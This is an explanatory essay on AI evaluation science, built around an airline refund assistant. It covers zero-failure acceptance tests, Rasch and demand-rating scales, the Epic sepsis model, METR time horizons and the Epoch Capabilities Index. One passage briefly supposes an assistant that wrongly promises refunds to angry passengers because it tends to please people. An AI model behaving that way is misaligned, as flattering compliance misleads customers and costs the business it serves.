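Shared definitions would also let organizations combine their evidence. Suppose ten airlines use an identical assistant under the same refund policy, and each tests it on 299 conversations without finding a wrong promise. Each airline can claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Together they can pool the 2,990 conversations and claim a rate below about 0.1%, but only if they define a wrong promise the same way and draw their conversations from similar operational profiles.

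None of this requires a latent ability, so engineers could accept it and agree on common definitions. Measurement researchers also want to compare systems that have answered different questions. In the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) explain how to do this with methods from educational and psychological testing. They distinguish scoring, which only assigns a number, from measuring, which connects the number to an underlying property. People trust a mercury thermometer because they understand how heat makes mercury expand, but they have no comparable explanation of why one model scores 86% on MMLU and another 84%.

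The textbook's starting point is the Rasch model, in which a system of ability θ has odds of e^(θ − b) of answering a question of difficulty b correctly. Dividing one system's odds by another's on the same question gives

e^(θ₁ − b) / e^(θ₂ − b) = e^(θ₁ − θ₂).

The difficulty cancels, so the comparison is the same whichever question the evaluator uses. Suppose one assistant correctly answers 80% of a set of questions of difficulty 0, and another correctly answers 70% of a set of difficulty 1. Their abilities are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and 1 + ln(0.7/0.3) = 1.85. The second assistant is more able despite its lower score, and the model predicts it would answer about 86% of the easier questions correctly.

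An airline can't build such a scale from its own results. Adding 1 to both θ and b leaves every probability unchanged, so the airline can't tell from one assistant's score whether the assistant is capable or the questions are easy. Evaluators need results from several systems that answered some of the same questions. Truong and Koyejo use data from a public leaderboard with 4,416 models and 21,176 questions, while the airline may have only one assistant and a few hundred conversations.

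The comparison also holds only if the model fits the data, and Truong and Koyejo warn that benchmarks often mix several abilities. But evaluators can use a bad fit to find faulty questions. If the Rasch model holds, systems that answer one question correctly should do no worse than other systems on any other question. Truong and other researchers looked for questions that broke this pattern in nine benchmarks. In the best case, experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions. In one kind of fault, the grader rejected "$7.00" because the expected answer was "7".

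An airline with results from enough assistants could check its own test this way, but it shouldn't remove every question that doesn't fit. Strict followers of Rasch discard such questions because they think they measure something else. If able assistants do unusually badly on a real question about missed flights, the airline should keep it, because passengers will still ask it.

### Stipulating what a word means

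Engineers can answer the fairness argument by defining "fair" in a contract. The airline and its supplier might agree that it means a gap of under 2 percentage points in wrongful refusals. The supplier then knows what it has to achieve, and the airline can't reject the assistant for being curt.

Writing a good definition involves much of the work that Wallach and colleagues recommend. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a procedure for writing one, using the example of a rail operator that wants a tool for screening job applicants. Staff and managers say what worries them, such as who benefits from the tool and who takes on new risks. The evaluators turn this worry into a construct, "fairness and equity", and look for observable signs of it. The results can inform decisions such as whether to go ahead with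 a pilot.

Holmes and colleagues point out that a tool that scores job applications can influence recruiters simply by showing them some applications first, especially when the recruiters are short of time. A contract that defined fairness only by the tool's scores would not cover this influence.

The larger weakness of the contractual reply is that passengers haven't signed the contract. If the airline advertises its assistant as fair, passengers will understand the word in its ordinary senses, and one who loses a refund because of clumsy English may reasonably call that unfair even if the gap is only 1.9 points. A contract also can't make a grader accurate. As with ranking tools that carry the same CE marking, two assistants could both be "fair" under very different limits.

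Holmes and colleagues would involve people affected by the choice of criteria, which partly answers the objection about passengers. They also want organisations to compare their records over time, which would reveal changes of definition but wouldn't convert old results into new ones. To convert them, the airline would have to apply both definitions to the same conversations, as with Bridgman's operations. The contractual reply therefore supports the claim that an assistant meets the fairness clause in its contract, but the claim that it treats customers fairly needs further support.

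### Concepts borrowed from human psychology

Engineers can also object that concepts from human psychology may not fit AI systems. Sühr and colleagues support this objection with a condition called measurement invariance. If a person and a language model have the same level of a trait, they must have the same probability of giving each answer to a question about it. In a simple version, the answer X to a question depends on the trait ξ through

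X = α + λξ + ε,

where α is a baseline, λ is how strongly the answer reflects the trait, and ε is noise. Suppose λ is 0.9 for people and 0.1 for language models. A difference of 2 units in the trait then changes a person's average answer by 1.8 points and a model's by only 0.2. An evaluator who interpreted both sets of answers in the same way would think that two very different models were almost alike.

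But the objection doesn't count against Wallach and colleagues' framework. Sühr and colleagues want better tests, not an end to measurement, and Wallach and colleagues also warn against naively giving AI systems tests designed for people. The objection also doesn't help with fairness to customers, which concerns how people fare, not a machine's psychology.

The objection is more convincing as a claim about what researchers can offer now. Sühr and colleagues list basic open questions, such as whether to treat a model as one individual or as a population. It is also unclear what a representative sample of models would be, since many of the roughly 4,500 on one leaderboard derive from a few base models. Rapid progress may make any such population outdated. Truong and Koyejo acknowledge that the population of models is arbitrary and that abilities can change sharply with each release, but they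 maintain that psychometric methods apply directly to AI.

Researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can change the order of the answers or the training data and observe the effect on a model, which may help them develop better tests. But an airline that has to choose an assistant this month can't wait for a validated scale of policy reasoning.

### Combining safety engineering and measurement

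Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, drawing on both safety engineering and measurement science. Wallach, Salaudeen and Koyejo are co-authors, so the agreement between these papers is less independent than it may seem.

They agree with the engineers that evaluators should study how systems behave on specific tasks in real settings and move away from vague targets such as "general intelligence". They cite a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the systems. They also want testable theories, consistent instruments and results that generalise, as the measurement researchers do, and they write that case-by-case approaches "rarely scale".

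Their history of car safety shows how the two can work together. Efforts to reduce accidents first focused on drivers, through education, licences and drunk-driving laws. As accidents kept rising, attention turned to car design and a new concept, crashworthiness, which later expanded in Europe to include pedestrian and cyclist safety. Engineers can set pass marks for any of these versions of safety. But a contract between a carmaker and a buyer would probably not have protected pedestrians, who are not party to it.

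Weidinger and colleagues recommend a similar process for AI, like the airline's practice of turning failures in live conversations into new tests. If monitoring showed that people often misunderstood working code written by a model, the developer could start testing whether the code was easy to read.

The analogy with cars does not show what better measurement would achieve by itself. Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate whom Weidinger and colleagues cite, attributed much of the improvement in road safety to enforcement of government standards, which led to recalls of millions of defective vehicles and tyres. AI evaluators mostly lack powers to enforce standards.

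Shared evaluation is also expensive. A single run of HELM, a Stanford collection of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and used 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that evaluators might start with high-risk uses, such as medicine, law, education and finance. Refund assistants would be a much lower priority, so airlines that wanted to compare them would probably have to agree on common definitions themselves.

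## Does a pass in one setting carry over to another?

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that anyone who calls a system fit for purpose is predicting that it will perform acceptably in future. An airline makes such a prediction when it calls its refund assistant fit for purpose. Burden compares AI evaluation with university admissions tests, which people use because they expect the results to predict how applicants will do at university.

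An engineer can agree, since the purpose of testing an assistant is to forecast how it will perform in later conversations. The harder problem is justifying the forecast. Random sampling justifies it as long as the assistant serves the passengers the airline sampled from. If the airline launches the assistant in Spanish, it needs some other reason to expect the same failure rate.

The assistant's design may give a reason to expect a pass in one setting to carry over to another. Suppose ordinary code reads the fare from the booking, decides whether a refund is due and inserts one of two fixed sentences, whose Spanish versions a translator has checked. A pass in English is then good evidence that the assistant will also pass in Spanish. If a language model instead works out the answer from the policy, the airline knows much less about why the assistant passed, and so about whether it will pass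 again.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose every non-refundable ticket in the airline's test has a fare code beginning with N. One assistant applies the refund policy, while another has learned to check only whether the code begins with N. Both pass, but on a new route with different fare codes, the second starts wrongly promising refunds.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this kind of difference can arise by chance. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that sets the starting point of training. The models scored about the same on ordinary tests but differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour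 that matters in use. They found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the training data reward the wrong solution. For example, one system for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining it on the same images would probably produce the same fault. With underspecification, a second training run may produce a different fault or none, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about another trained the same way.

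These experiments are old, and they used models trained for particular tasks. An airline that buys access to a large language model gets one fixed model, but each new version comes from further training and could pass the old test for different reasons. *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation* (2026) found a related gap between people and a GPT model labelling language data. Largely the same skills were hard for both, but their errors on individual items were almost uncorrelated.

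D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for any required behaviour that an ordinary test doesn't guarantee. Their stress tests compare results for different groups, change the source of the data, or alter one detail of an input to check whether the output changes. An airline does much the same when it tests missed-flight cases separately or changes only a passenger's name. Underspecification is therefore a reason not to rely on one average score, but it is as much a reason to write more acceptance tests as to measure abilities.

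### The sepsis model

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), checked the Epic Sepsis Model's scores against the records of 27,697 patients. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of those stays (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a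 perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported. It also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

Epic disputed the study. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. The gap between the two results therefore reflects a different definition of sepsis as well as a different hospital, and the study can't show how much each contributed.

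Later studies of the same model had AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A good result at one hospital evidently did not reliably predict a good result at another. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several possible reasons, including that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a high score may come too late to be a warning.

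Epic released a second version in 2022 and reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, after each system had adjusted the model using data from its own past patients.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
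| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the company's claim held up, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But the pass mark still didn't carry over between sites. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's cut-off of 37, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's cut-off of 14.

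The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the model's scores that early. In Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

Wong, Currey and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the model locally, as an engineer would. Their results don't show how much the local adjustment helped, because version 2 is also a different kind of statistical model.

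### Rating tasks by their demands

Measurement researchers hope to make such forecasts by describing tasks and systems on the same scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt. Burden and Hernández-Orallo co-wrote it, so it is not independent support for their earlier arguments.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, five concern knowledge, and the other two concern how unusual the question is and how long it takes to answer. Ratings run from 0 to 5 or more. A story in which Sally looks for a marble where she left it, unaware that Anne has moved it, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer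 is to guess.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its ratings of a sample agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

The levels are meant to have a fixed meaning. In the supplement to the 2026 *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues explain that a question is at level l if a group of 10^l people has about a 95% chance of including someone who answers it correctly. By the zero-failure rule, about 3% of people could answer a level-2 question and 0.3% a level-3 question. But GPT-4o assigned the levels from written descriptions, not from people's results. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to tie the levels to human performance by starting from questions with recorded human results and using a language model to help estimate how the world's population would do.

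### From ratings to an ability profile

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues run it on the questions and group the questions by their rating on that scale. At each level, they keep only questions that rate no higher on any other scale, so that a model doesn't fail an easy chemistry question because its logic is hard. They calculate the share of correct answers at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve falls to 50%.

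For knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 questions for Llama-3.1-405B, a model made by Meta. It answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability score was 4.3. Repeating the hardest questions many times would have lowered its average below 40% without changing its success rate at each level or its ability score.

Repeating the calculation for all 18 scales gives an ability profile. Unlike the Rasch model, this method takes the difficulty of the questions from the rubrics and needs no results from other systems, so an airline with only one assistant could use it.

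A profile can also explain failures. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in understanding language but 2 in logical reasoning. If a refund question rates 1 for language and 4 for logic, the model will probably fail it, and the airline can see why. It could then simplify the policy or move the reasoning step into code.

The profile is less useful for a strict pass mark, because it defines ability as the level at which a model is right half the time. On a standard S-shaped curve with slope s, success reaches 99% about 4.6/s levels below the ability. A model with an ability of 4.3 would reach 99% at level 2.0 if s is 2, but at level 1.2 if s is 1.5. Some models may never reach 99%, because their curves can start below 100% even at level 0, as Zhou and colleagues note.

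### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues made their main forecasts with a separate predictor for each of 15 language models, rather than with the ability profiles. Each predictor was a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. It learned from the 19 ratings of each question and whether the model had answered it correctly.

The researchers compared it with two predictors that used the text of the questions: a random forest given the average of the words' numerical codes, and a small Llama model fine-tuned to make the predictions. They tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks, then on tasks kept out of the training data, and finally on whole benchmarks kept out of it. The table gives average AUCs, weighted towards more accurate models. The AUC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets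 right than to one it gets wrong.

| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word codes | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

A model's average score would give 0.5 in every row, because it assigns the same probability to every question. The demand ratings were no better than the trained Llama on familiar tasks, but they lost less accuracy when the questions changed. The word codes did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, which suggests that they reflected patterns specific to the old ones.

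Predictions based on demand ratings also weakened most for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a shortage of very hard questions. Newer models would make that shortage worse, and the researchers propose extending the scales to level 10.

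These results are good evidence that success on one set of questions can help predict success on another, but the predictions aren't nearly accurate enough for the airline. On new benchmarks, the predicted probabilities were off by nearly 4 percentage points on average. With an error of that size, the airline couldn't use a forecast of 0.8% wrong promises to tell whether the assistant met the 1% limit.

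### Other tests and criticism

Several later papers build on the scales or test similar methods, but none independently repeats the main experiment. *Beyond Scores* (2026) used a different set of fine-grained abilities to predict 41 models' answers on one mathematics benchmark from their answers on another. The average AUCs were between 0.77 and 0.86. This supports the general idea, but two mathematics tests are more alike than an exam and an airline's website.

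A language model may also perform differently inside different software. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimated the ability of a coding agent's language model separately from the contribution of the software around it. These ability estimates had a correlation of 0.974 with estimates from a single, fixed software package. The paper notes that the correlation may be this high partly because each model ran in only about three packages on average. It may therefore be weaker evidence that ability carries over than it appears.

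Zhou and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the profiles. Most questions make several demands at once, so each curve depends partly on which demands occur together in the benchmarks, and only about 300 questions test understanding of other minds. They also discuss an old dispute about whether the distances between numbers on an ability scale mean anything. Some psychometricians hold that a scale can be stretched or squeezed without fitting the answers any worse, as long as the order stays the same. On that view, a model that moves from 2 to 4 has improved but hasn't doubled its ability.

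Ability ratings also don't measure what a system tends to do, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues is different from what it can do. An assistant might understand the refund policy perfectly and still promise money to an angry passenger because it tends to please people. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of Zhou's co-authors, who warns that he is probably biased, says he hopes to extend the scales to such tendencies. Until researchers do that, a high ability rating gives the airline little protection against this kind of failure.

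### The cost of retesting

Engineers can avoid these difficulties by repeating the acceptance test in each new setting. Suppose the airline group works in five languages, has four refund policies and offers its assistant by website and by phone. That makes 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 settings. Testing each setting with 299 conversations takes 11,960 conversations for every version of the language model. If a clerk needs two minutes to check each conversation, checking them all takes about 400 hours, or ten weeks for one person.

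Running forty tests also leads to more mistaken decisions. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.2% is good enough, but it has a 45% chance of failing each zero-failure test, so on average the airline would wrongly reject it in 18 of the 40 settings. The longer test, which allows four wrong promises in 913 conversations, would reduce that to one or two settings, but the airline would have to check 36,520 conversations in total.

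A single sample of 299 conversations drawn from all 40 settings would require less testing than a separate sample for each, but if the settings were equally common, each would contribute only seven or eight conversations, too few to show much about any of them.

Running Zhou's full set of questions takes 16,108 answers for each model, enough for about 54 of the airline's tests, and the airline has 40. But software can mark most benchmark answers, and every customer can use the same results. For each new setting, a language model only has to rate a sample of questions. Fewer benchmark questions may also be enough, because Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same profiles from a smaller selection, and *Scales++* (2025) uses the scales to choose smaller test sets. However, the airline would get a rough forecast instead of a check against its 1% limit.

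The airline could use the forecast to decide where to test first. If the ratings show that one country's refund policy demands much more logical reasoning than the others, the airline could test the assistant thoroughly on that policy and delay the launch there. A low rating elsewhere wouldn't justify skipping the test, since the assistant might fail for a reason the scales don't cover.

Retesting is feasible when the buyer knows the settings, can recognise a wrong answer and can test without harming anyone. The four health systems met these conditions. They had records of past patients and a clinical definition of sepsis, and after introducing version 2 they ran version 1 in the background for comparison. A hospital could also run a new model in the background before its staff rely on it. But Michigan needed four months to collect 1,345 cases, so it couldn't repeat such a test for monthly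 updates.

There can also be too many settings to test. If two more yes-or-no differences matter, such as whether the passenger has a connecting flight and whether a travel agent made the booking, the airline's 40 settings become 160 and its 11,960 conversations become 47,840. Burden warns that the number of tests needed to cover a task grows exponentially. Zhou's 19 scales have six levels each, so testing every combination once would take 6¹⁹ questions, or about 609 trillion. Many of those combinations would never occur, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know in advance which ones will come up in its customers' work.

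## What can be forecast from pass-fail results?

Suppose an airline wants software to rebook passengers after a cancellation, and will accept it only if it succeeds in at least 80% of attempts. The airline tests three successive versions of a language model, which succeed 1%, 5% and 20% of the time, so all three fail. From the pass-fail results alone, the airline couldn't tell these models from three that each succeeded 1% of the time, or estimate when a later model might pass.

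Forecasters can look for a trend in the success rates. Percentages are awkward for this because they can't go above 100, so forecasters often use log-odds instead. The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures.

| | Success rate | Odds of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1% | 0.01 | −4.6 |
| Second model | 5% | 0.05 | −2.9 |
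| Third model | 20% | 0.25 | −1.4 |
| Pass mark | 80% | 4 | 1.4 |

The log-odds rise by about 1.6 per generation, so the odds roughly quintuple. The pass mark is 2.8 above the third model's log-odds, or 1.7 generations away. If the trend holds, the fourth model will succeed about 55% of the time and the fifth about 86%, so the fifth will pass. Extending a straight line through the percentages would instead put the pass more than six generations away.

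The airline needs more test runs to forecast when a model will pass than to decide whether a current model passes. Twenty attempts would usually be enough to reject the first model. But even with 100 attempts per model, the 95% range for the rise per generation is about 0.6 to 2.6, so the first passing model could be anywhere from two to five generations ahead. With 1,000 attempts per model, the forecast narrows to two or three generations ahead.

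These forecasts don't require assuming a latent ability. The airline extrapolates a success rate it has observed, much as software engineers extrapolated failure counts, and doesn't need to know why the rate is rising.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that allow the same calculation for the company's own research work. The estimated success rate of its agents on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. All four results would fail an 80% pass mark. On the log-odds scale, the two success rates rose by 1.0 and 1.3 in seven months, and if they kept rising at that pace, both would reach 80% around September 2027.

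Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and a change in the mix of tasks could also have raised the averages. In another breakdown, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

### Sudden abilities

A record of four fails followed by a pass makes an ability seem to appear all at once. Researchers have debated a similar pattern in language models since 2022, when Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring, because a benchmark may give credit only when the whole answer is right.

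The rebooking task shows how this can happen. Suppose it takes ten steps, all ten must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability q. The overall success rate is then q¹⁰. Overall rates of 1%, 5% and 20% correspond to per-step rates of about 63%, 74% and 85%. Each new model is about 11 points better at every step, but the overall rate rises by 4 points the first time and 15 points the second.

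Scoring the steps also changes the forecast time to a pass from 1.7 generations to 3.4. The log-odds of success on each step rise by about 0.6 per generation, and an overall rate of 80% requires 97.8% per step. The fourth model should succeed 55% of the time according to the forecast from overall results, and 40% according to the forecast from step scores. A few hundred attempts with that model would help the airline choose between the two forecasts.

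A jump in the pass rate can still be real when partial-credit scores rise smoothly. A passenger whose rebooking fails at the tenth step still has no seat, so a rapid rise in complete successes matters to the airline even if each step improved gradually. Some tasks also have no obvious steps to score. The argument about scoring is a good reason to record partial results, but a smooth curve found afterwards doesn't prove that anyone could have forecast the jump.

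*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) provides some evidence that forecasting is possible. Earlier scaling laws related performance to a model's size or the computation used to train it, and fitting them usually meant training many models of different sizes. Ruan and colleagues instead used about 100 publicly available models. They assumed that a few underlying capabilities determine performance on many tasks, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into those capabilities, which let them combine results from different families.

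"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" reports that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve and are predictable from small models. It also reports that simpler benchmarks can predict how well models such as GPT-4 work as agents. GPT-4 had been public for a year by then, so this was not a forecast made in advance, but it supports using a latent scale to predict results on a different kind of task.

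### Tasks without a history

Now suppose the airline adds a harder task, rebooking a family across two airlines. The third model succeeds 2% of the time. The supplier has withdrawn the earlier models, so the airline can't test them on this task, and it can't estimate a trend from one result.

The airline can use a latent scale to make a forecast for the new task. If the Rasch model holds and both tasks reflect the same ability, the log-odds should rise by 1.6 per generation on the new task too. They start at −3.9 and need to reach 1.4, which takes 3.3 generations. The airline can make this forecast without having seen any progress on the new task, but it must assume that progress on one task carries over to the other at the same rate.

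Evaluators also need a scale that covers both easy and hard tests if they want to track a trend over several years. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models soon get nearly full marks on a new benchmark, and scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones.

### METR's time horizon

The nonprofit METR places tasks on a single scale by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

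METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

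where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and β equal to 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about 2.4 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort it. Like an ability profile, a time horizon is therefore little help with a strict pass mark.

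In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks and estimated that the longest horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do.

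METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

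A success rate of zero is hard to extrapolate because its log-odds are minus infinity. If a model fails all of 20 attempts, its true success rate could be anything up to about 14%. Giving marks for partly useful designs might show whether models are getting closer to passing.

### What keeps time horizons comparable

Time horizons are comparable over time only if the time a task takes humans is related to its difficulty for AI in the same way at every task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by allowing the relationship to be nonlinear. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's estimates rose from about 3.5 minutes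 for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of that growth may have come from the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the change in trend to the new tasks, which it says probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

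The estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks estimated to take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

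The doubling time is steadier because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the trend. For example, if METR's best programmers did the hardest tasks, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

Even a reliable trend applies only to tasks like METR's, which are mostly software tasks that a computer can mark. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that many of these tasks are unrealistic, and that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. A model's success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third, so a buyer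 interested in a particular task still has to test the model on it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds its scale from benchmark scores without using human times. In the Epoch AI *Methodology* for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the Rasch model with a slope added for each benchmark. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the scores of many models, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

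The slope determines how much a given gain in capability changes a score. Epoch's example uses two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4.

| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The ECI's units are arbitrary: Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and may revisit these anchors. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166. By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is 24 points above GPT-5 in about 15 months, or roughly 19 points a year. Small differences between editions may mean little, because Epoch changed its method during 2026 to estimate uncertainty better (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian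 model*).

To forecast scores on a new benchmark, evaluators first need scores from several models on it to estimate its difficulty and slope. Suppose the difficulty is 180 and the slope is 0.1. A model with a capability of 174 should score about 35%, and a score of 80% needs a capability of about 194. At 19 points a year, the best models would reach that level in about a year.

Forecasting from an overall index also requires assuming that one number describes a model well enough. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170, but its 164 in software engineering was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A forecast for a coding task based on the overall index would put the two models in the wrong order. Forecasters must also assume that a benchmark stays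 equally difficult. If developers train later models on its questions, those models' scores rise and the index counts the increase as capability.

A common scale can also show whether progress is speeding up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the research behind the ECI, proposed this use, and METR has since applied it to Anthropic's own version of the index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A list of passes could not produce this figure, but the figure assumes that a point represents as much improvement at the top of the scale as lower down. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's wider conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,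 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### How earlier forecasts fared

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) gives forecasts for January 2026 on three benchmarks, with separate figures for low and high elicitation. Elicitation is the effort developers put into prompts, tools and other software around a model.

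| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation | When high elicitation would reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |

One forecast for RE-Bench, which tests AI research, is a score of 0.73 in January 2026 and a score of 1, equal to human experts, around December.

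Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The high-elicitation forecast was fairly close, at six points above that score, while the low one was 27 points below it. But the two forecasts are so far apart that any result from the low 50s to the high 80s would have been close to one of them or fallen between them. The intervals for the date of reaching 90% are also about two and three years wide, so they would be of limited use to a company planning a product.

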